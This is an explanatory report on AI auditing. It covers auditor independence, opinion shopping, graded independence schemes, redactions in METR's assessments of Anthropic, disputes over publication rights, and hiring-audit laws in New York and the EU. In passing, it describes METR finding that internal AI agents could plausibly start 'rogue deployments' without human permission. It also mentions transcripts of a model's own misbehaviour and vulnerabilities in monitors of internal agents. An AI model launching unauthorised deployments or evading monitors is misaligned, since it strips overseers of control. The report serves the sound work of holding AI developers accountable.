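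Suppose two reports, one at AAL-1 and one at AAL-2, both conclude that a model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers know that the AAL-1 auditor had a few weeks and took most of the developer's statements on trust. They can expect that the AAL-2 auditor repeated some of the developer's tests and checked that the audited model was the one in use. The AAL-2 conclusion therefore deserves more weight, even though the wording is the same. The level describes only the strength of the evidence, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

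Audits won't always match a level. The investigation of OpenAI's agents had internal transcripts and six days on site but no access to the main model, so it doesn't fit any row of the table. The results of Goyal and colleagues also suggest that deeper access adds little to some audits, so a black-box fairness audit with plenty of data might deserve more confidence than its level implies. An auditor should state the level and list where the audit exceeded it or fell short.

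### Who chose and paid the auditor

Readers can learn little about an auditor's independence from the usual labels. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a first-party audit as one a company conducts of its own products, a second-party audit as one conducted by a customer or the customer's contractor, and a third-party audit as one conducted by an "ostensibly independent" body. They add that some people would call a consultant hired by the developer a third party, while others would say the audit was not external because the developer paid for it. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer had picked and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and sometimes could veto the publication of bad results.

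In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) offer a workable definition: an auditor is independent if it has no contract with the audited company or, where that company pays, if rigorous safeguards protect against conflicts of interest. They work for or with BABL AI, which performs such audits, and they take the second arrangement from financial auditing, where it is normal. Under their definition, readers need to know what the safeguards were before accepting that an auditor paid by the audited company is independent.

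Independence of either kind seems uncommon in the research literature. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach, which the reviewers attribute partly to limited access. The 75% may be the share of documents that don't describe outside vendors taking part, which would be a loose measure. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and the search ended in November 2024, so the review is better evidence of what researchers were designing than of what auditors do now.

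A useful disclosure begins with who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether the fee depended on the result. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the result, but that a fixed fee doesn't guarantee independence, because the auditor may still think future work depends on a favourable report. Taking no fee doesn't guarantee it either, since a small nonprofit could come to depend on gifts such as METR's free use of OpenAI's models.

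Many experts own shares in the developer, so excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they hold. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and developers.

Other work for the developer can affect an auditor's independence more than the audit fee does. A firm that earns $200,000 from an audit and $5 million from consulting for the same client has an obvious reason to be lenient. In other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these thresholds would suit frontier AI, where there are so few possible clients, but a report can still state what percentage of the auditor's fees comes from the developer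 so that readers can judge.

Dependence on future access is harder to report because no money changes hands. An evaluator whose research requires early access to new models could lose its main source of material by displeasing one company. It can at least disclose what access it has, whether it is negotiating for more, and whether the developer can withdraw access without giving a reason.

Lam and colleagues argue that someone who designs and runs a test may be too close to it to judge it fairly, so they prefer auditors to check evidence that the developer has produced. This probably makes auditors less attached to the tests, but it also lets the developer choose most of the evidence. Auditors should report which tests they ran and which they only checked.

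### Opinion shopping

A developer that doesn't like one auditor's view can look for a more lenient auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping. This can work even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a system is borderline, and each competent auditor has a 25% chance of approving it. If the developer consults five auditors whose judgements are independent, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If one does, the public sees only that auditor's favourable report.

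The developer has to disclose its dealings with other auditors, because the auditor who wrote the report may not know about them. It should name any auditor it approached about the same system, or dismissed, in the past year or so, and say why the work didn't go ahead. Some reasons will be innocent, such as price or a lack of staff.

Brundage and colleagues think that standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for an auditor, since a developer could no longer look for the one who would accept the least access or the weakest reporting duties. A developer could still look for a sympathetic auditor. Ziosi and colleagues list stronger remedies from earlier research, including pooled or public funding and the rotation of auditors from a regulator's list.

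### AEF-1 and graded independence

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, meant to settle some of these terms in advance. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. By their account, it has prominent independence requirements and obliges evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also forbids payment that depends on the results. They suggest that watchdogs check whether published assessments meet AEF-1's requirements on the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication.

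Two computer scientists have proposed going further and grading independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, are concerned with AI agents, which companies now audit and also use as auditors. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
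|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves. | The same model, tools and hosting. | The system, since the evidence is its own account. |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation. | A different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting. | The operator or provider, since the evidence is the provider's logs. |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays. | A different model family, vendor and tools. | Nobody unnoticed once the records exist, though the provider could invent them beforehand. |
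| 3 | A firm that a regulator or other third party appoints and pays. | No shared component that learned from data. | Nobody unnoticed, unless they compromise the secure hardware that produced the records. |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the developer's model to read the system's account of its own behaviour, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If either party keeps the origins of its technology secret, the second score can't exceed 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

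The second column covers mistakes shared by the auditing and audited agents, which rules about money can't prevent. Two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools the audited agent may fool the auditing agent too. METR and Redwood's investigators faced a version of this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of its own misbehaviour.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the effect with an agent that checks a company's invoices. An internal team audits it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses come from causes it shares with the first, so it catches only about 10% of the faults that the first agent missed. If the team reports 60% of what it finds, as they also assume, it reports about 6% of those faults. This figure applies only to the two types of fault that show up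 in the logs. The audit finds nothing in the other two types they consider, one of which is an operator rewriting the logs. These figures come from assumptions, not from measurements of real audits.

Taking the lowest score makes sense if a dishonest developer can attack whichever point is weakest. But the three scales measure different things, so a 2 on one may not be as good as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, and in their model an audit that scores 1, 2 and 3 is actually weakest on the second scale. A single number also doesn't show what needs fixing, since an audit could get 0 because of its auditor, its software or its logs. Auditors who adopt the scheme should publish all three scores, as the proposal requires.

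The scheme grades financial independence fairly crudely. It gives a 2 in the first column to every outside firm that the audited company hires and pays, whether the company supplies 1% or 90% of the firm's income. AEF-1's disclosure of financial dependence would distinguish between those two firms, while the graded scheme would reveal shared models and alterable logs. An auditor could use both without much repetition.

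### Deep access and close relationships

Many evaluators would say that deep access and strict independence are incompatible, because developers show their most sensitive material to people they trust, and trust usually comes from working together. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can see far more than an outsider with a customer account. Goyal and colleagues describe a range from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. By that reasoning, strict rules on independence could exclude the people best placed to find problems.

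This is partly true of audits that depend on the developer's goodwill, as most audits of frontier AI do, but an auditor with a legal right to see documents doesn't need that goodwill. Other industries give auditors access in other ways. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment and found that all of them had some way to get confidential information. Davis and colleagues point to a medical device programme that gives regulators full access to the systems they audit, and argue that intellectual property is no reason to treat AI differently.

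Until AI auditors have such rights, it seems sensible to divide the work. Outsiders with no ties to Corvane can judge DoseGuide's answers about doses through the public website if they ask enough questions. Somebody probably has to look inside the company to check whether Corvane gives auditors a more careful version than patients get, and that person may need Corvane's trust. The auditors can state in the report who made each finding, so readers know which ones rely on a close relationship with the company.

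## Withholding information and saying what was withheld

Auditors who work inside a company learn more than they can responsibly publish. Corvane's complaint records contain patients' names, its engineers' notes would interest a competitor, and any prompt that makes DoseGuide give dangerous advice would work for other people too. The usual reasons for withholding such material are privacy, hazardous detail, security, trade secrets and the candour of internal reviews. How much withholding each reason justifies depends on what readers would learn from the withheld material and whether a summary would avoid the harm.

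### What each reason justifies

Privacy is the easiest to protect, because nobody needs patients' names to judge DoseGuide. The auditor can report how many complaints concerned a wrong dose and how serious the errors were. Readers may still be able to identify someone from a small count, for instance if only one complaint involves a rare disease, so the auditor may have to merge categories. The auditor can identify interviewed staff by department rather than by name.

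A summary also works well for most hazardous details. Suppose the pharmacists who red-teamed DoseGuide made 150 attempts and found four prompts that got it to explain how to poison someone. Anyone could copy the prompts if they were published, but reporting only that four of 150 attempts succeeded would help a hospital judge the risk while giving a poisoner almost no help.

Security is usually a reason to delay publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A precise description of such a vulnerability helps attackers much less once the developer has fixed it. The auditor can therefore publish the number and severity of the vulnerabilities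 immediately and the details later, preferably by an agreed date. Without one, a developer could keep the details secret indefinitely by never fixing the vulnerability.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the secret may itself be the evidence. A rival can't copy DoseGuide from its error rate, but the best evidence of how fast a company's research is speeding up may be its training methods and use of computing power. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with past dealings with AI companies says this overlap can lead to arguments and to redactions in the published version.

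A summary can still reveal a trade secret. If an auditor writes that "a cheaper training method explains most of the gain", rivals learn that such a method exists, which may be the most valuable part of the secret. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

When a developer calls a disclosure harmful, it may also mean either that the company could lose money or that other companies could build dangerous systems sooner. The public has much more reason to care about the danger than about the company's profits, and may even benefit when rivals learn from a report. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competing AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal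 capacity.

The prospect of disclosure can make people less candid before anything is public. Some industry commenters warned the NTIA that staff may leave their doubts out of an internal review if they expect outsiders to read it. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator that summarises articles by machine, METR has acknowledged that a developer might avoid looking for risks that it would have to disclose.

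A summary only partly solves this problem. If Corvane's engineers know that any serious doubt will appear in the summary, they have nearly the same reason to keep quiet. Publishing the doubt without naming or quoting the person who raised it probably helps more.

The candour argument can justify withholding drafts, messages and interviews, but not the results of tests that the auditor ran itself, since those didn't depend on anyone's frankness. And a developer can't easily avoid looking for a risk if somebody else decides which tests to run. Without such limits, a developer could use candour to justify withholding any bad news. Charnock and colleagues recognise that developers may worry about the reputational and legal consequences of what evaluators find. They propose giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information and leaving editorial control with the evaluator,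 so that nobody can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR could state its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, safety work may have less and less time to catch up.

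Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

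METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The table gives Bot Mutiny's figures, with the earlier pace set to 1.

| Basis | Pace of improvement |
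|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, models from all developers | 1.4 |

Other analysis choices give a range of estimates, and at the low end of that range there is hardly any acceleration. The figure is lower when all developers' models are included, and METR offered two explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

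METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considered this share substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the original. The missing evidence matters because both the doubling and the 80% are judgements that draw on more than the index.

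### The redactions, and what readers can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In line with the principles it had published on October 14, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR did this in a redaction summary at the top of its report, which describes what the developer removed and whether it mattered. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

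METR followed this with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It stated that this table, or a note in the text, covers every redaction important to its conclusions. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so readers may know that something important is missing without learning much about what it is. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day under the same redaction rights, but its summary has no such warning about the majority of the evidence.

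Readers can still scrutinize some of the argument. They can ask whether an index built from benchmarks is a good measure of research progress, and they can see that the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices. They can also compare the estimate with the record of public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump when Claude Mythos was released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The case for a lasting acceleration is much stronger with Anthropic's internal models included, so METR's conclusion gets the least support from the scores that outsiders can check most easily.

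Readers can check far less of what METR concluded about the future. By Mowshowitz's account, METR found no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. That conclusion may be the one that matters most to a government deciding how urgently to act. The redacted analysis is also plausibly a trade secret, since a rival who knew which bottlenecks remained would know where to spend money.

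Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This goes further than METR did, since the "most informative" evidence isn't necessarily the most alarming. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Cotra had proposed a useful standard for such cases in September. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. METR could not meet this standard for most of its key evidence. Cotra acknowledges that METR and Redwood had not fully met it in their August investigation at OpenAI either. They published an appendix on their methods but not the prompts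 they gave to the AI agents that read the transcripts.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

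Both of White's reasons are stronger against publication than against a confidential reading, which White did not offer the committee. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the remaining danger is a leak. That danger is real, but it calls for secure handling. The letter also combined the commercial reason with the one about speeding up rivals, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have withheld the evidence if only its profits had been at stake.

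White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This agreement gives the conclusions some support because Anthropic has seen the evidence, but the company also has an interest in how people read the report. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might attract investors and worry regulators, so it is hard to know which way this interest would sway the company.

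### The option to leave silently

Developers can withhold a whole assessment as well as parts of one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR non-public information and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop.

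METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its non-public information could be published, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part.

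The option to leave biases what the public sees, because companies with bad results have more reason to use it. Suppose 20 companies join an assessment, and ten of them have weak safeguards. Six of those ten leave, along with one company that has sound safeguards. The public report then covers 13 companies, of which four, or 31%, have weak safeguards, although the share among the original 20 was 50%. Every statement in the report could be correct, and no redaction would be visible.

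The four named companies may have been the only ones that ever joined METR's pilot, but readers cannot tell because the terms let participants leave silently. It is therefore safest to apply the findings to those four and not to the industry. This option could also have influenced the report even if no company used it, because an evaluator who fears losing a participant has a reason to be gentle. METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and had made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

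METR's redaction summary for the pilot is much more reassuring than the one it wrote in November. METR states that companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked in the report. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without disclosure in the text. The summary also can't cover a company that left the pilot.

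One remedy is to name the participants before the work begins. If that would scare companies away, the evaluator could publish only how many started and how many finished, although there are so few frontier developers that people would soon guess who had left. METR presumably judged that letting companies withdraw unannounced was better than having no pilot, which is reasonable for a first attempt. This practice is harder to defend for regular assessments, because each report would again leave out the companies with the most to hide.

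Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. After that, Anthropic would have found it harder to withdraw quietly, because people would probably have noticed if no report appeared.

### The dispute over publication rights

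Anthropic's announcement came two days after Reuters reported on a private argument about how much evaluators could publish. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

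According to the same account, the companies worried most that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

The evaluators' argument was about independence. Anthropic and OpenAI already choose who examines them, and some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how they are examined. A developer that also edits the report could try to avoid an unwelcome finding both when it chooses the evaluator and when it edits.

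Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms because they were still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

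The terms also vary between contracts. According to the text of one contract seen by Reuters, the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reader who sees only the words "editorial independence" can't tell which of these arrangements applies, so the audit report has to set out the terms.

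The fear of leaks is reasonable, but it is a better reason for rules on handling information than for control over reports. An evaluator who wanted to pass secrets to a rival wouldn't do it in a public report. METR already gives each confidential model a codename, lets only the researchers on an evaluation see that model's output, and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they work for a competitor. But some precautions would weaken the audits. Staff may speak less freely to evaluators if a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two developers at once would make it harder for one team to compare the developers.

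Anthropic's right to sign off reports by new firms is the hardest of these terms to defend. Inexperienced evaluators probably make more mistakes, but a developer can correct them by commenting on a draft, as companies did in METR's pilot. The power to approve a report also lets the developer block a correct finding. Readers most need an unedited report when the firm is new, because they have no earlier work to judge the firm by.

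### What to write in a redaction summary

When little is missing, a redaction summary can be brief and still tell readers much more than "some material has been removed". After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online reply: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. None of them had affected the conclusions.

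When more is missing, the summary should say who could redact and on what grounds, what kinds of information they removed, and which conclusions depended on it. It should also record any redaction that the auditor opposed. For the invented audit of DoseGuide, it might read:

> Corvane could remove personal data, trade secrets and details that would help someone misuse DoseGuide. It removed four prompts that produced dangerous advice, and the instructions it gives the chatbot. Our finding on dangerous advice depends on the prompts, and we give the number of attempts and successes in full; none of our findings depends on the instructions. Corvane also asked us to remove the number of wrong doses. We refused because that number fell under none of the agreed grounds for removal.

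The agreed grounds matter because Corvane could have removed the number of wrong doses without a reason if it had been free to redact anything non-public. Charnock and colleagues would likewise have the evaluator say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

Readers still depend on the auditor to describe the redactions fairly, but a second reviewer who sees both the full and redacted versions can check that description. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It found that the reasons Anthropic had stated publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Such a review gives readers some assurance about the redactions without revealing the withheld text, but the reviewer has to be independent of whoever made the redactions.

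### Four degrees of openness

A developer and an auditor can publish everything, publish a redacted report with a summary of the redactions, give the full report only to a regulator, or publish only the conclusion. The table lists these options from most to least open to the public.

| Option | What a reader can conclude | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Whether the evidence supports the auditor's judgement | That the auditor recorded the evidence honestly |
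| Redacted report with a redaction summary | Which findings the visible evidence supports, and which depend on missing evidence | The auditor's reading of the missing evidence, and its account of the gaps |
| Full report to a regulator only | That an official body can check the work | The regulator's skill, and its willingness to act |
| Bare conclusion | That a named auditor reached this judgement | Nearly everything else |

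A full report gives outsiders the best chance of finding a mistake, including one that neither the auditor nor the developer noticed. DoseGuide's auditor could publish a nearly full report, because the reasons for withholding information apply to little more than patients' details and a few prompts, but a frontier developer has more to protect.

The value of a redacted report depends on how much important evidence is left. Readers lose almost nothing if the developer removes only names and a few dangerous prompts. But if it removes most of the evidence that persuaded the auditor, as Anthropic did in November, the report gives almost no evidence for some conclusions. Readers can identify those conclusions from the redaction summary, then rely on METR's calculations for the index and on its reputation for the rest.

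Giving the full report only to a regulator suits evidence that is both secret and important, such as the analysis of bottlenecks at Anthropic. The regulator can question the auditor, compare several companies and act on what it finds. But the public learns little, and a regulator without enough expertise may simply accept the auditor's view. PulseAugur's summary of METR's earlier note mentions sharing information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries as ways to limit the harm of disclosure. Combining private access with a redacted public report would be better than either alone.

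Charnock and colleagues would take problems first to the company's board or a similar oversight body, and to governments only if the concerns are serious and other safeguards have failed to resolve them. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the scope, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet carried out. They also want the developer to publish a response that states which recommendations it will adopt. Readers could then see whether the developer acted on a recommendation even if the reason for it was redacted.

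Readers can trust a conclusion published without evidence only about as much as they trust the auditor. That may be enough for a hospital group that has worked with the same auditor for years and can call to ask what "fit for use" covered. But a reader who doesn't know the auditor can't tell whether the audit was careful or lenient. Cotra sees this as a reason for evaluators to publish their evidence even when readers already trust them, because otherwise a developer can hire a friendly evaluator without outsiders noticing the difference.

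## What laws require audits to publish

In most of the audits described so far, the developer and the auditor agreed on what to publish. A law can take that choice away. *Required Evaluations* (2024), another chapter of the NTIA's report, favoured legal requirements for independent evaluation where the risks warrant them, as a check on false claims and an incentive to build better evaluations. Opponents cited the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the lack of standards. HRPA, a human resources association, opposed compulsory audits of hiring software because there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias.

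New York City had already passed a law that gets around this last objection by prescribing the measure itself.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or screens job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer in the city can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

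The law's measure is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the group selected most often always has a ratio of 1. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but not age or disability.

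The regulations, which the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) reproduces with the city's answers to common questions, also say what the employer has to put on its website:

- the date of the latest audit, and the date the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation of it;
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios;
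- the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know.

An auditor may skip the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to justify this and still give the group's size and rate. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must include the reason for using it and its source.

This is a reasonably good scope statement for a single number, but it includes very little about method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A reader of the summary may not learn whether the auditor ran the tool or only did calculations on a spreadsheet from the vendor.

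### Why the data source matters

Suppose an employer's tool selects 120 of 400 applicants in group A and 42 of 200 in group B. At a second employer, the same tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 280 of 1,000 in group B. An auditor could calculate the impact ratio for group B from either employer's data or from both combined.

| Data | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
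|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Second employer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.93 |
| Both | 420 of 1,400 (30%) | 322 of 1,200 (26.8%) | 0.89 |

The pooled figure is close to the second employer's because that employer supplied five-sixths of the applicants in group B. All three ratios are correct and use the prescribed formula. The city's rules let the first employer rely on the pooled audit as long as it contributed its own data, so it could lawfully publish the pooled ratio of 0.89.

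The difference matters because US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The first employer's ratio is 0.70 on its own data and 0.89 on the pooled data. Applicants who read that the data came from several employers know that 0.89 isn't this employer's own ratio, but they can't calculate the 0.70 because the rules don't require separate figures for each employer.

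Pooling can also hide differences within one company. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1 because the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from each group overall. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that auditors should measure ratios for each position, as existing employment standards do. It notes that this may contradict the city's worked example, which seems to merge data from different positions and different employers.

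Readers can use the published counts to judge whether chance could explain a gap between groups, a calculation the law doesn't require the auditor to make. With the first employer's numbers, the nine-point gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tool had selected 12 of 40 and 4 of 20, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.67, but the gap would be smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

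Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark either. New York City's guidance states that employers don't have to take any particular action because of an audit's results. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 has complied with the law, although it may be violating federal, state or city discrimination law. Local Law 144 therefore relies almost entirely on somebody reading the summary and acting on it, which they can't do if the employer never posts one.

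### How many employers published anything

Few employers seem to have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and the required notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some won't have used an automated tool. The law largely lets employers decide whether their tool meets the definition, and others may have decided that theirs didn't, for instance because a recruiter makes the final choice. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

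Auditors also had difficulties. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, write that audit quality is likely to be inconsistent because there is no agreed procedure. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected published audits for *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) and found, among other problems, issues with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. They built compliance software for the same law, so they know the audits well but have a commercial interest in them.

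The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team found 17 possible cases among the companies it reviewed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The team couldn't be certain about these cases because, like the students, it had difficulty telling who was exempt. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard.

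The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department struggled most to identify breaches when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants most need the department in those cases, because they have no way of knowing that a tool assessed them. The department accepted most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

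Weak enforcement may also bias the published ratios. A first violation carries a fine of at most $500, while a published ratio of 0.40 could be evidence in a discrimination suit. An employer with a bad result may reasonably prefer to risk the fine, so the published ratios are probably better than average. A simple fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool, which would show which employers use one without publishing an audit.

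### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act takes nearly the opposite approach, prescribing no single measure. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year of whether they have met their legal duties. These duties include assessing the risks their services create and explaining how their algorithms recommend content.

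Article 37 of the act requires the auditor's report to include the period covered, a declaration of interests, the specific elements audited, the methodology, the main findings and the outside parties consulted. The report must also give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An opinion other than positive must come with recommendations and a timetable. If the auditor couldn't examine something or couldn't reach a view, the report must explain why. This requirement covers the exclusions that voluntary reports most often fail to disclose.

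The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with its own risk assessment and its response to the recommendations. It may remove confidential information, or details that would endanger security or harm users, but it must give the European Commission and the national regulator the complete version and its reasons for each removal.

The companies published their first audits in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, the consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in AI assurance, audited Wikipedia. A Commission regulation had given the auditors a common template but no common set of tests. It required "reasonable" assurance, a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

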